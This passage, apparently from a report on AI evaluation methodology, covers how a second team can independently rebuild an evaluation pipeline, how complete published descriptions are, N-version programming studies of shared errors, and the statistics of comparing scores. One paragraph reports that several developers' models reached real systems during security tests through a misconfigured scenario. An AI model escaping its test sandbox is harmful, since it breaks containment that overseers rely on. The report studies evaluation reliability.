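A second team that starts from the written method tests the description as well as the code. If the team cannot work out a setting, or works it out differently, it has found a gap in the description that every reader of the published score also faced. For instance, a team working from CyberMetric's paper would have scored Primus-Merged 40 points higher than the released code does, which would have exposed the conflict over temperature at once. But many disagreements will come from gaps in the document, and somebody has to look into each one.

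Starting from the original code removes most of those disagreements, but it also removes many useful ones. A programmer who sees that the code divides by the number of readable answers may well do the same without thinking. Omissions are even easier to copy. For example, the grader in τ-bench never restored the agent's database, and someone reading its code would have had to notice that this step was missing.

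The best argument for using the code is that the documentation is often too poor to work from. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues could not recover 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone. The code is also the best record of what produced the score.

A go-between can avoid this problem by reading the code and answering the second team's questions in writing. Software companies use a similar arrangement, called a clean room, to build compatible products without copying a competitor's code. The go-between has to describe what each step is meant to achieve, not how the code does it. The instruction "stop the output at the first line break" would pass on RedSage-Bench's error, while "keep only the model's final answer" would not. The answers should go into the specification, and the questions are worth keeping because each one shows where the description was incomplete.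 The second team can read the code once both sets of results are in.

### How complete published descriptions are

Few published descriptions would let a second team start work without asking questions. One way to find what they leave out is to check them against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria include the number of items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation and the number of runs.

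Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests in these reports, two analysts separately judged whether the developer had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then settled the disagreements and sent the verdicts to the companies for comment.

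OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risks. Anthropic managed at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies often left out different things. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. Together, the companies at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, counting the best entry from any report for each. None gave an example question, and none gave full details of the elicitation, which a second team would badly need.

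These were among the most detailed reports of their time, but they appeared before STREAM, and current reports may be better. Meeting every STREAM criterion still wouldn't guarantee that an outsider could reproduce a result. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to help readers judge evaluations, and they note that some results depend on private models, harnesses or tests.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, applied a much less demanding standard to far more results, about 102,000 for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For ordinary benchmarks they checked for only two settings, temperature and maximum output length. For agent benchmarks they also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these fields was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the plan and limits were missing for every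 agent benchmark. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers reported none of the basic settings, while outsiders reported 16.6% on average. The team also checked each benchmark for 28 fields of broader documentation, such as its goals and known limitations, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of them.

The data on individual runs come from Every Eval Ever, a community project that stores results from many sources in a common format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the collection has about 230,000 results. Model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time and gave the temperature less than 25% of the time. Because the two projects share data, these figures don't independently confirm those in *Evaluation Cards*.

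Both projects may overstate how much evaluators leave out, because some of the data comes from leaderboards, and software that copies a score from one page can miss settings on another. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes its testing parameters, prompt templates and rules for extracting answers on a separate page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

In *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers can seldom check for conflicts. More than one organisation had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). That threshold is not adjusted for chance, which can produce a gap of about that size on a test as small as GPQA Diamond. Chance is less likely to explain the largest conflicts, since IBM Research reports that scores on nominally identical evaluations can vary by as much as 20 points.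 Researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for the same Llama model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and concluded after a long investigation that the evaluators had used different harnesses. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores when results conflict.

The project's researchers also reran tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard. Most of their results matched the official ones, and they traced the mismatches to defects in procedure.

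### What NIST asks evaluators to record

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a later version by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) discusses a newer draft, which covers how much AI helps people carry out a task and does not replace AI 800-2.

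The NIST AI 800-2 draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses each of its practices. NIST wants evaluators to document their settings, including the number of trials per item, and to track results over time. According to DCOD, the settings to record include temperature and reasoning effort. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item alongside the total. Item-level results matter because a total of 70% can come from an agent that always fails the same tasks or from one that fails different tasks in each run. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

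The network's July guide, which builds on this draft, gives a fuller list of what evaluators should record: the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the generation and scoring settings, and the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact version of the software.

These records are better suited to a rerun than to an independent reproduction. The commit hash leads to the code that the second team should avoid reading. A complete list of settings also doesn't distinguish those that define the measurement from those that somebody picked because the software needed a value. A first team that follows the guidance still has to mark which settings define the measurement.

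### Items that the first team cannot share

Some test items are too dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about making weapons. Others stop being useful once developers can train on them. ISED recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for model developers. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need may receive dangerous items. Everyone else should get a description of how the evaluators created and validated the dataset, with enough metadata, and possibly some synthetic examples, to interpret the results.

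The simplest solution is to choose a second team that can pass the vetting. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow US government evaluators from several agencies to test models in classified settings, and that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Two agencies could each build a pipeline for the same secret items under such an arrangement, although the agreements don't call for a second pipeline. NIST's draft recommends canary strings, unique sequences that help reveal whether a model has seen the questions in training, as DCOD explains. The owner of the items could put a different string in each team's copy, which might help trace a leak.

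A team without clearance can still write the software. The owner sends the second team the specification, a description of the item format and some invented examples. The team builds its pipeline, tests it on the examples and sends it back. The owner then runs the pipeline on the real items and returns a verdict for each item number, without the item text. The examples have to include awkward cases, such as items with several correct options, because a team that has seen only single-answer items could easily write a scorer that mishandles the others. Disagreements are harder to investigate, because somebody with clearance has to read the transcripts, and that person may well belong to the first team.

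A neutral body can also hold the test items. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme, begun in July 2026, in which data owners submit test sets and NIST measures leading models on them while keeping the data out of training. It starts with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST supplies the same metrics and scoring for everyone, so the scheme does not by itself create two pipelines. But an owner who had already tested a model with a separate pipeline could compare those results with NIST's.

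Under all of these arrangements, the model's host may still see the test items, because it can read what evaluators send to the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as half of a mutual privacy problem, in which the evaluator and the model's owner each need something the other wants to keep private. For instance, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, while the owner wants to see the test questions. A second team adds another set of needs, and possibly secrets of its own. Bucknall and colleagues discuss cryptographic and hardware-based ways to let each side use what it needs without seeing it. In March 2026, NIST's AI centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined on methods for confidential evaluation, according to Edwards.

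If a developer cannot publish the details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. This is a weaker check than reproducing the evaluation with a second pipeline, because a setting can look sound to an expert reader and still fail on a newer model, as SecEval's output limit did.

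## Building a second pipeline whose errors differ from the first

A second pipeline exposes a mistake in the first only if it handles the same case differently. Two programmers working independently can still misread the same sentence, overlook the same edge case or trust the same faulty library. No published study seems to have measured how often separately built evaluation pipelines share errors like these. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have compared separately written programs since the late 1970s.

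In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. Some systems use only two versions and raise an alarm when they differ. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold. Engineers have also proposed testing programs in pairs, by running both on a huge number of cases and accepting the output whenever the two agree, without checking anything by hand. Independent reproduction checks evaluation results in much the same way and relies on the same assumption, that two programs will seldom make the same mistake.

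### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values.

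The students could consult books but not each other. They got 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The test cases were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. They counted a failure whenever at least one of a program's 241 output values for an input was wrong.

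Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst got 99.0% of the inputs right. To test whether the programs failed independently, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more would fail on the same input if they did. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is P₀ times the sum of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all programs. The chance that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recalculates this from the observed failure rates and gets about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

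Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The faults that appeared in only one program were often slips, such as a wrong array index.

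One possible explanation is that compilers and ordinary tests catch slips more easily than misunderstandings, so the faults that survive testing are more likely to be ones that separate builders share. If so, a second pipeline is less useful, because the builders' own tests will already have removed many of the errors it would be best at finding.

Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the shared faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Separating the teams geographically didn't help much either, since every shared fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

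Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later found that some programs failed on the same inputs even though their mistakes seemed unrelated, because certain unusual inputs caused trouble in several parts of the calculation. Similarly, an unusually long answer from a model could lead two pipelines to mark a correct answer as wrong for different reasons. One might cut the answer off at the output limit, while the other keeps the whole text but picks out the wrong letter.

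### The critics and the reply

The main critics of Knight and Leveson's study were Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with explicit requirements for diversity, protocols for communication and rules for isolating the teams. The critics thought Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise that lacked these controls. They also thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a program with a six-page specification was too small to allow much variety.

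In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had isolated their programmers in the same way as their critics had, and that some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart. The students did their own testing first, and the 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment. On average the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, far less often than the programs in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554 lines and the critics' own Pascal program had 1,288, but both sizes are tiny by industrial standards.

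The critics cited their own study, in which identical faults were rare, but they had counted faults in the code and never tested whether the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran that test on 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

That seems to settle whether separately written programs fail independently, but not how large the problem is in other kinds of software. Knight and Leveson had studied one small programming task and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they said the result might not extend further.

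According to the reply, the critics' specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms as well as intermediate results for the programs to compare. The resulting programs differed mainly in things like how they passed variables around. If programs this similar rarely disagreed, that would be weak evidence that either is right. The same would be true of two evaluation pipelines built from a specification that dictates the software as well as the measurement.

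### The same experiment with coding agents

Coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little human help) have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models, each running in one of five agent systems. Each model attempted the program in three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 12 of the other 21 never produced the required program.

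The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Although 27 never failed, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates how correlated the failures were, because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among programs in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as expected.

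The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of these 121 pairs, 87 combined different agent systems and 81 combined different languages. The published counts imply that 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and that two others shared the remaining ten.

Most of this came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

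Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis better supports a narrower claim, because the circle mistake is a geometry error rather than a flaw in the specification. They did find a real ambiguity in how to measure an angle. Two readings of the text are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers with the number-comparison routine that Knight and Leveson included in the specification to prevent spurious disagreements over rounding. How much a shared specification contributes to shared mistakes is still largely unknown. According to Shape of Code, people often raise the question, but there is no known published study of it.

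Using different vendors and languages evidently doesn't guarantee different errors, but the choice of agent mattered here. All 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex ran without failure, so any of them would have exposed the circle mistake in another program. If the first program had the mistake, a second picked at random from the other 47 would have a 17 in 47 chance (36%) of having it too.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote on each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the worst program's own errors, but the shared mistake remained in every group where at least two programs made it.

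The 1986 programs also benefited from voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that groups of three failed about 19 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. In data from the NASA experiment, the improvement ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on the simulated conditions. Littlewood and colleagues therefore doubted that several ordinary versions would always be better value than one good one.

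### How much changing the model helps

The anti-missile program is a single task, so one tricky piece of geometry could dominate the result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. The team discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on a larger set of ordinary and extreme inputs.

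On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict, and on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, 72% did. Part of the excess may arise because some inputs are harder than others, which makes programs fail together even when their programmers have nothing in common. The statistical baseline doesn't account for this because it treats all inputs of the same type as equally hard. The cause makes little difference to someone hoping that a second program will catch an error.

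Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the possible benefit from voting the programs achieved. They divided the actual gain in reliability by the gain that independent failures would have given, so a value of 1 would mean the programs did as well as independent ones. Groups of three scored 0.43 overall. Restricting what could vary within a group gave these results:

| How the three programs were chosen | Share of the independent gain |
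|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Changing the model had the largest effect. Changing the prompt made little difference, so asking one model to be unconventional is a poor substitute for using another model. Adding more programs from the same model didn't help either, and the share was 0.24 with five programs. The best pair of models reached 0.59, so some combinations are much better than others.

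Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure, most of which came from considering a grid's overall size but ignoring how its values were arranged. Comparing such programs can still reveal that something is wrong, because their failures differ.

A program's average reliability rose only from 0.88 to 0.90 with three versions and to 0.91 with five. No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS. All the models in the study are well behind those available in December 2026. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which gives some reason to hope that newer models will fail more independently. But repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

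### Comparing two pipelines is different from voting among three

These voting results don't measure what share of errors a second pipeline will catch. A vote among three programs gives the wrong answer if two make the same mistake, even when the third is right. When two pipelines are compared, an error goes unnoticed only if both give the same wrong output, since one correct pipeline is enough to create a disagreement. The disagreement doesn't show which pipeline is right, so somebody has to investigate. An evaluator can usually wait for the result, while an aircraft may need an answer within a fraction of a second.

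One of the critics, Mark Joseph, had objected in 1988 that Knight and Leveson counted programs as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed. They replied that a voting system with no correct majority has still failed. They were right about voting systems, but a comparison of two pipelines would catch these failures because the outputs differ.

The 1986 data look much better by this measure. Knight and Leveson published how many programs failed on each input, and those counts imply that a randomly chosen second program would also have failed on only about 2% of the inputs where the first one did. The equivalent figure for the 2026 agents is about 15%. Both averages depend heavily on one poor program with thousands of failures of its own, so neither is a good estimate for evaluation pipelines.

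Comparing two programs can also reveal a fault they share. The four programs that compared cosines failed on between 71 and 206 inputs each, but that fault caused two or more of them to fail together on only eight occasions. Any two of these programs would have disagreed many times over the full million inputs. The circle mistake was worse because 16 of the agents' programs failed on exactly the same inputs and nowhere else. No two of those 16 would ever have disagreed, however many inputs they ran on.

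Graders are especially prone to matching errors because their verdict is often just right or wrong, so two graders that both misjudge an output must agree. Suppose the model answers the flask question correctly by writing "Answer: the third option". One pipeline finds no letter, and the other extracts the A from "Answer". Both mark the answer wrong, but their extracted answers differ, so each team should store the extracted answer along with the verdict.

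### What to make different

The second team can make six parts of its pipeline independent of the first team's. This is more than in the experiments on N-version programming, because many errors in an evaluation pipeline come from outside the code that the team writes.

| Part to make different | Errors this can expose | What the pipelines may still share |
|---|---|---|
| People | Personal misreadings and unwritten assumptions | Mistakes that the subject makes easy |
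| Coding agents | Habits of a particular model | Similar training data |
| Libraries | Faulty defaults, retries and text parsing | The services that the libraries call |
| Graders | Narrow matching rules and a model grader's blind spots | The rubric and answer key |
| Execution environments | Missing tools, memory limits and wrong network settings | Files supplied with the items |
| Model access routes | Request limits and faults in serving | The model itself |

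Choosing people from different employers or cities separates the pipelines only weakly, as the two universities showed. One programmer with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs as the mistakes of a student with none. Choosing people with different expertise is probably more useful, though neither study tested it. The cosine mistake came from a poor understanding of numerical analysis, so somebody trained in that subject would have been a good choice to write the second program. If an evaluation concerns laboratory work and a software engineer wrote the first pipeline, the second team should include a biologist who has done such work and can question what the software counts as a correct answer.

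Two teams that use the same coding agent to write their pipelines may be less independent than they appear. They should record which agent and model wrote each part, and the second team should use a model from another developer. The agent should not have access to the first pipeline's code, including any copy on the public internet. It may still have been trained on that code, which is hard to rule out for a well-known evaluation. This is a good reason to have a person write the parts where repeating a mistake from the first pipeline would do the most damage, such as the rule that decides what counts as an answer.

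**Libraries.** A newly written pipeline can still get most of its behaviour from libraries. If both pipelines use the same library to send requests, they get the same default output limit and the same treatment of failed requests. Switching from Python to Rust forces a change of libraries, which may help more than the change of language, since that brought only a small gain in the contest problems. The second team can keep libraries for basic arithmetic, which have had far more testing than anything it could write. It has more reason to replace a library that extracts answers from a model's output, which may have had very little testing.

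Both teams' graders need the same standard for success, but they can apply it in different ways. If the first grader searches for text, the second might use a model to read the answer. If both use models, the models should come from different developers. Even then, agreement between them is only moderate evidence that the grades are correct, since both could reward a fluent but incorrect explanation. For a propensity evaluation, the second grader could check the file system's record of opened folders instead of the agent's account of its actions.

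In an agent evaluation, the second team builds its isolated execution environment from the written requirements instead of copying the first team's. The two environments will also differ in harmless ways, and the second team should expect to spend some time ruling those out.

Running the second pipeline through a different host can make its errors more independent, but that host may not serve quite the same model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025, and early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Two pipelines that used the affected service at the same time could have agreed on a score that was too low. A reasonable compromise is to run the full comparison through the specified host and repeat a sample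 of items through another route, or on another day if there is only one route.

Few teams will be able to change all six. The tests that the first pipeline's builders ran on it can help a team decide which to change first. If those tests covered the grader thoroughly but nobody checked the environment, a separate environment is likely to be more useful than a separate grader. A multiple-choice evaluation has hardly any environment to rebuild, so a new prompt builder and answer parser matter more.

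### Shared frameworks

Many evaluators build on a shared framework instead of writing everything themselves. One widely used framework is Inspect, an open-source package created by the UK's AI Security Institute that handles tasks such as calling models, running tools, recording transcripts and applying graders. Each evaluation adds its own items, prompts and scoring.

Using a popular framework is sensible for most single evaluations. A team that writes its own retry code has to discover every unusual error itself, while the framework already handles many of them. When one user reports a bug, everyone who updates gets the fix. Common transcript formats also make results easier to inspect.

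A fault in a shared framework can affect every evaluation that uses it. If two teams build pipelines on Inspect but write their prompts and graders separately, comparing their results can reveal errors in those parts, but not in how Inspect handles a long conversation, because both pipelines run the same code for that. Even an obvious bug could look like a property of the model if every evaluator reported the same low score.

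Evaluators can look for such faults when they change frameworks. METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, moved from its Vivaria framework to Inspect and re-evaluated models on it, according to OpenAI. METR also expanded its task set at about the same time. To isolate the effect of the framework, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks, harness and grader on both frameworks.

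A supplier of evaluations can also become a common point of failure. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had reached real systems during security tests. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a report by Irregular, which supplied the tests, these incidents came from the same misconfigured scenario. The disclosures had made them look like separate events. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names three affected developers.

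The three developers used the same scenario, so their tests counted as only one evaluation for the purpose of finding faults in it. They might have looked independent from the outside because each developer had tested its own models. The error was also rare. Irregular found such incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so 500 runs would include one less than 5% of the time. A second team that built its own environment from the written description could have noticed, before running anything, that the network settings were different.

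A commentary in SC Media recommends that testers keep a dated record of every run so that customers can check whether a newly discovered fault affected their tests. The record would include the harness and environment versions, the network access actually in force, and the safeguards. Two teams could also use such records before a comparison to check whether they were about to use the same component.

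The first team can keep using the Inspect framework while the second writes a small program that calls the model directly for a sample of the items. This is easy for a multiple-choice test. For an agent evaluation, the second team needs to replace more of the framework, but it can start with a few tasks that involve long conversations, failed tool calls and retries, since a simple conversation may never run the code that needs checking.

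### Using the developer's harness as a baseline

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to use Codex as "a common floor". Evaluators may build other harnesses, but they should at least run a baseline with the agent software users are likely to rely on. OpenAI worries that a stripped-down interface can make a capable model look weak. In its own cybersecurity tests, for example, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed a long history but kept what was relevant to the task.

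Running the model in an existing harness such as Codex, as a baseline, is a good safeguard against weak elicitation. Suppose an outside team builds a harness in a week and its agent repeatedly loses track of what it has already tried. The team might report that the model can't complete a dangerous task that any Codex customer could get it to complete. Running the baseline would expose the problem, because a large gap between the two scores would suggest that the team's harness, rather than the model, caused the low score.

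The request also reduces independence. If OpenAI and an outside evaluator both use Codex, a fault in how it shortens histories or retries commands will affect both results. The developer of the model under test also controls the software that determines how well the model performs, so a change made for ordinary users could lower scores on a dangerous-capability test without anyone intending it. Codex's command-line program is open source, so outsiders can at least inspect it.

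The second team can run both Codex, as the baseline, and its own harness on the same items, using its own environment and grader for both. If its harness scores higher, Codex was not drawing out the model's full ability, and the capability estimate should go up. If Codex scores higher, the team's harness probably needs more work, but the team should first check that the extra successes are real and that Codex isn't giving the agent access to something the task forbids. If the budget allows only one harness, Codex is the safer choice when the main worry is underestimating the model, and a separately built harness is more informative when several evaluators have already reported similar scores with Codex.

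## Running both pipelines and comparing their results

The second pipeline's builders freeze it before they see the first team's score. The two teams then set a tolerance, the largest difference they will treat as agreement, and run both pipelines on the same model. They compare the total scores, then the results for each item. Finally, they exchange stored outputs so that each grader can score both sets.

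### Freezing the second pipeline

To freeze a pipeline, the second team stops changing its code and settings and sends a record of the exact version to someone outside both teams. The first team does the same with its score and item-level results. Neither team can then quietly revise anything after seeing the other's numbers.

The second team has to debug its pipeline before this point without using up the items it needs for the comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final score. That split suits a team searching for the best prompt, but here it would leave too few items for a precise comparison. A quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 50, and at 77% accuracy a score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6 points. The second team can instead debug on invented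 items, or on the real items with a different model, and save all 198 for the comparison. It should also read a few of the target model's answers to invented items, because settings that work for one model can fail with another.

The network considers preregistration best practice. In preregistration, evaluators write, review and approve both their experiments and their draft reports before they start work on the model. For an independent reproduction, the plan should state the number of runs, the treatment of failed requests, the tolerance and the statistical test.

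### Adjusting a pipeline until it matches

Keeping the second team blind to the first score conflicts with the common advice, also given by the network, to compare early results with published scores. Epoch AI says it routinely tries to replicate known scores when it uses outside hosting companies, some of which cut answers short or ignored the requested reasoning effort. Comparing early results this way is useful for a team that wants a usable score of its own, but it defeats the purpose when the team is supposed to be checking the published score.

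Suppose the correct score is 77%, but the first pipeline cuts off long answers and reports 71%. The second pipeline is sound and gets 77%. Its builders assume they have made a mistake, so they try another prompt, then another temperature, then a shorter output limit, which brings the score down to 71%. They stop there and report that they have reproduced the result, when they have actually copied the first pipeline's fault without seeing its code.

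Agreement is evidence that the first pipeline is sound only if it is more likely when that pipeline is sound than when it is faulty. Suppose a blind comparison produces agreement 80% of the time when the first pipeline is sound and 10% of the time when it is faulty. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the first pipeline is sound by eight. If the second team keeps adjusting its pipeline until the scores match, it will report agreement almost every time, whether or not the first pipeline is sound, so agreement barely changes the odds. Even a few adjustments can make a match with a wrong score likely. If each new setting has a 25% chance of landing within the tolerance of a wrong score, five attempts will produce at least one match 76% of the time.

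For a well-known model, the second team has probably seen the published score. It can still debug its pipeline on another model, freeze the pipeline, and report the first frozen result, whatever it is. If the comparison then reveals a mistake in its own code, the team can fix it, provided it can justify the fix without mentioning the score. It should report the corrected result separately.

The measurement network ran into this problem in 2024, under its earlier name. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and got scores more than 5 percentage points apart. The teams shared code and traced the gap to answer parsing and token limits. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. The correction was probably right, but the 96.2%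 doesn't independently confirm the American score, because the Singapore team reached it after the teams had compared code. The institutes suggested preregistering later experiments.

### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should depend on the decision the score supports. If a 3-point error would not change what anybody does about the model, 3 points is a sensible tolerance. The teams then plan enough runs to measure a difference that small, rather than widening the tolerance to fit their budget.

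Two studies in other areas justify their tolerances in different ways, and neither tolerance would mean much for a different evaluation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also gives results for 5 and 7 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows 5 points within a group of similar models because the next group was 30 to 48 points away.

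A tolerance can also be too wide to exclude the effect being tested for. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, used 5 points as both its tolerance and its threshold for a real effect. As the paper acknowledges, its finding of equivalence therefore does not rule out an effect right at the threshold.

### Comparing the totals

If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 77% on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3.0 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is about 4.2 points if each score has a standard error of 3.0 points.

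The conventional significance test flags a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors, which here is 8.3 points. A fault that lowers the score by 6 points would therefore go unflagged about 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ (80% power), each pipeline needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

items. For a 3-point difference at 77% accuracy, that is about 3,100 items per pipeline, almost 16 times as many as GPQA Diamond has. The noise is smaller near the top of the scale. At the 96% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2 points.

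### Matched items and repeated runs

These formulas treat each pipeline's items as a fresh sample from a large pool of similar questions. But both pipelines use the same 198 questions, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions, and uses GPQA Diamond to show that the usual formula gives intervals that are much too wide for the fixed set. Comparing two pipelines tests whether they agree on this set, so 4.2 points is probably too high an estimate of the noise.

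What remains is the variation in a model's answers when it gets the same question again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two sets of results on the same n items. With K runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n)

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of repeated answers to one item, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the two sides varies from item to item. Miller's example compares two different models on 198 questions. Going from 1 run to 10 lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further runs can't lower it below about 6.6 points, because the models differ in which questions they tend to get wrong and ω² stays the same. When two sound pipelines test the same model under equivalent settings, the model should have the same chance of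 success on each item in both. That would make ω² zero, and with the example's other numbers, 10 runs would be enough to detect a difference of 3.6 points.

To use the formula, the teams need values for σ₁² and σ₂², which they can estimate from repeated runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a simple statistical model fits the data from many tests well. In that model, the two variances add up to p(1 − p). For GPQA Diamond at 77%, this gives:

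| Runs per pipeline | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ignoring that the items match | 4.2 points | 11.8 points |
| 1 | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 8 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |

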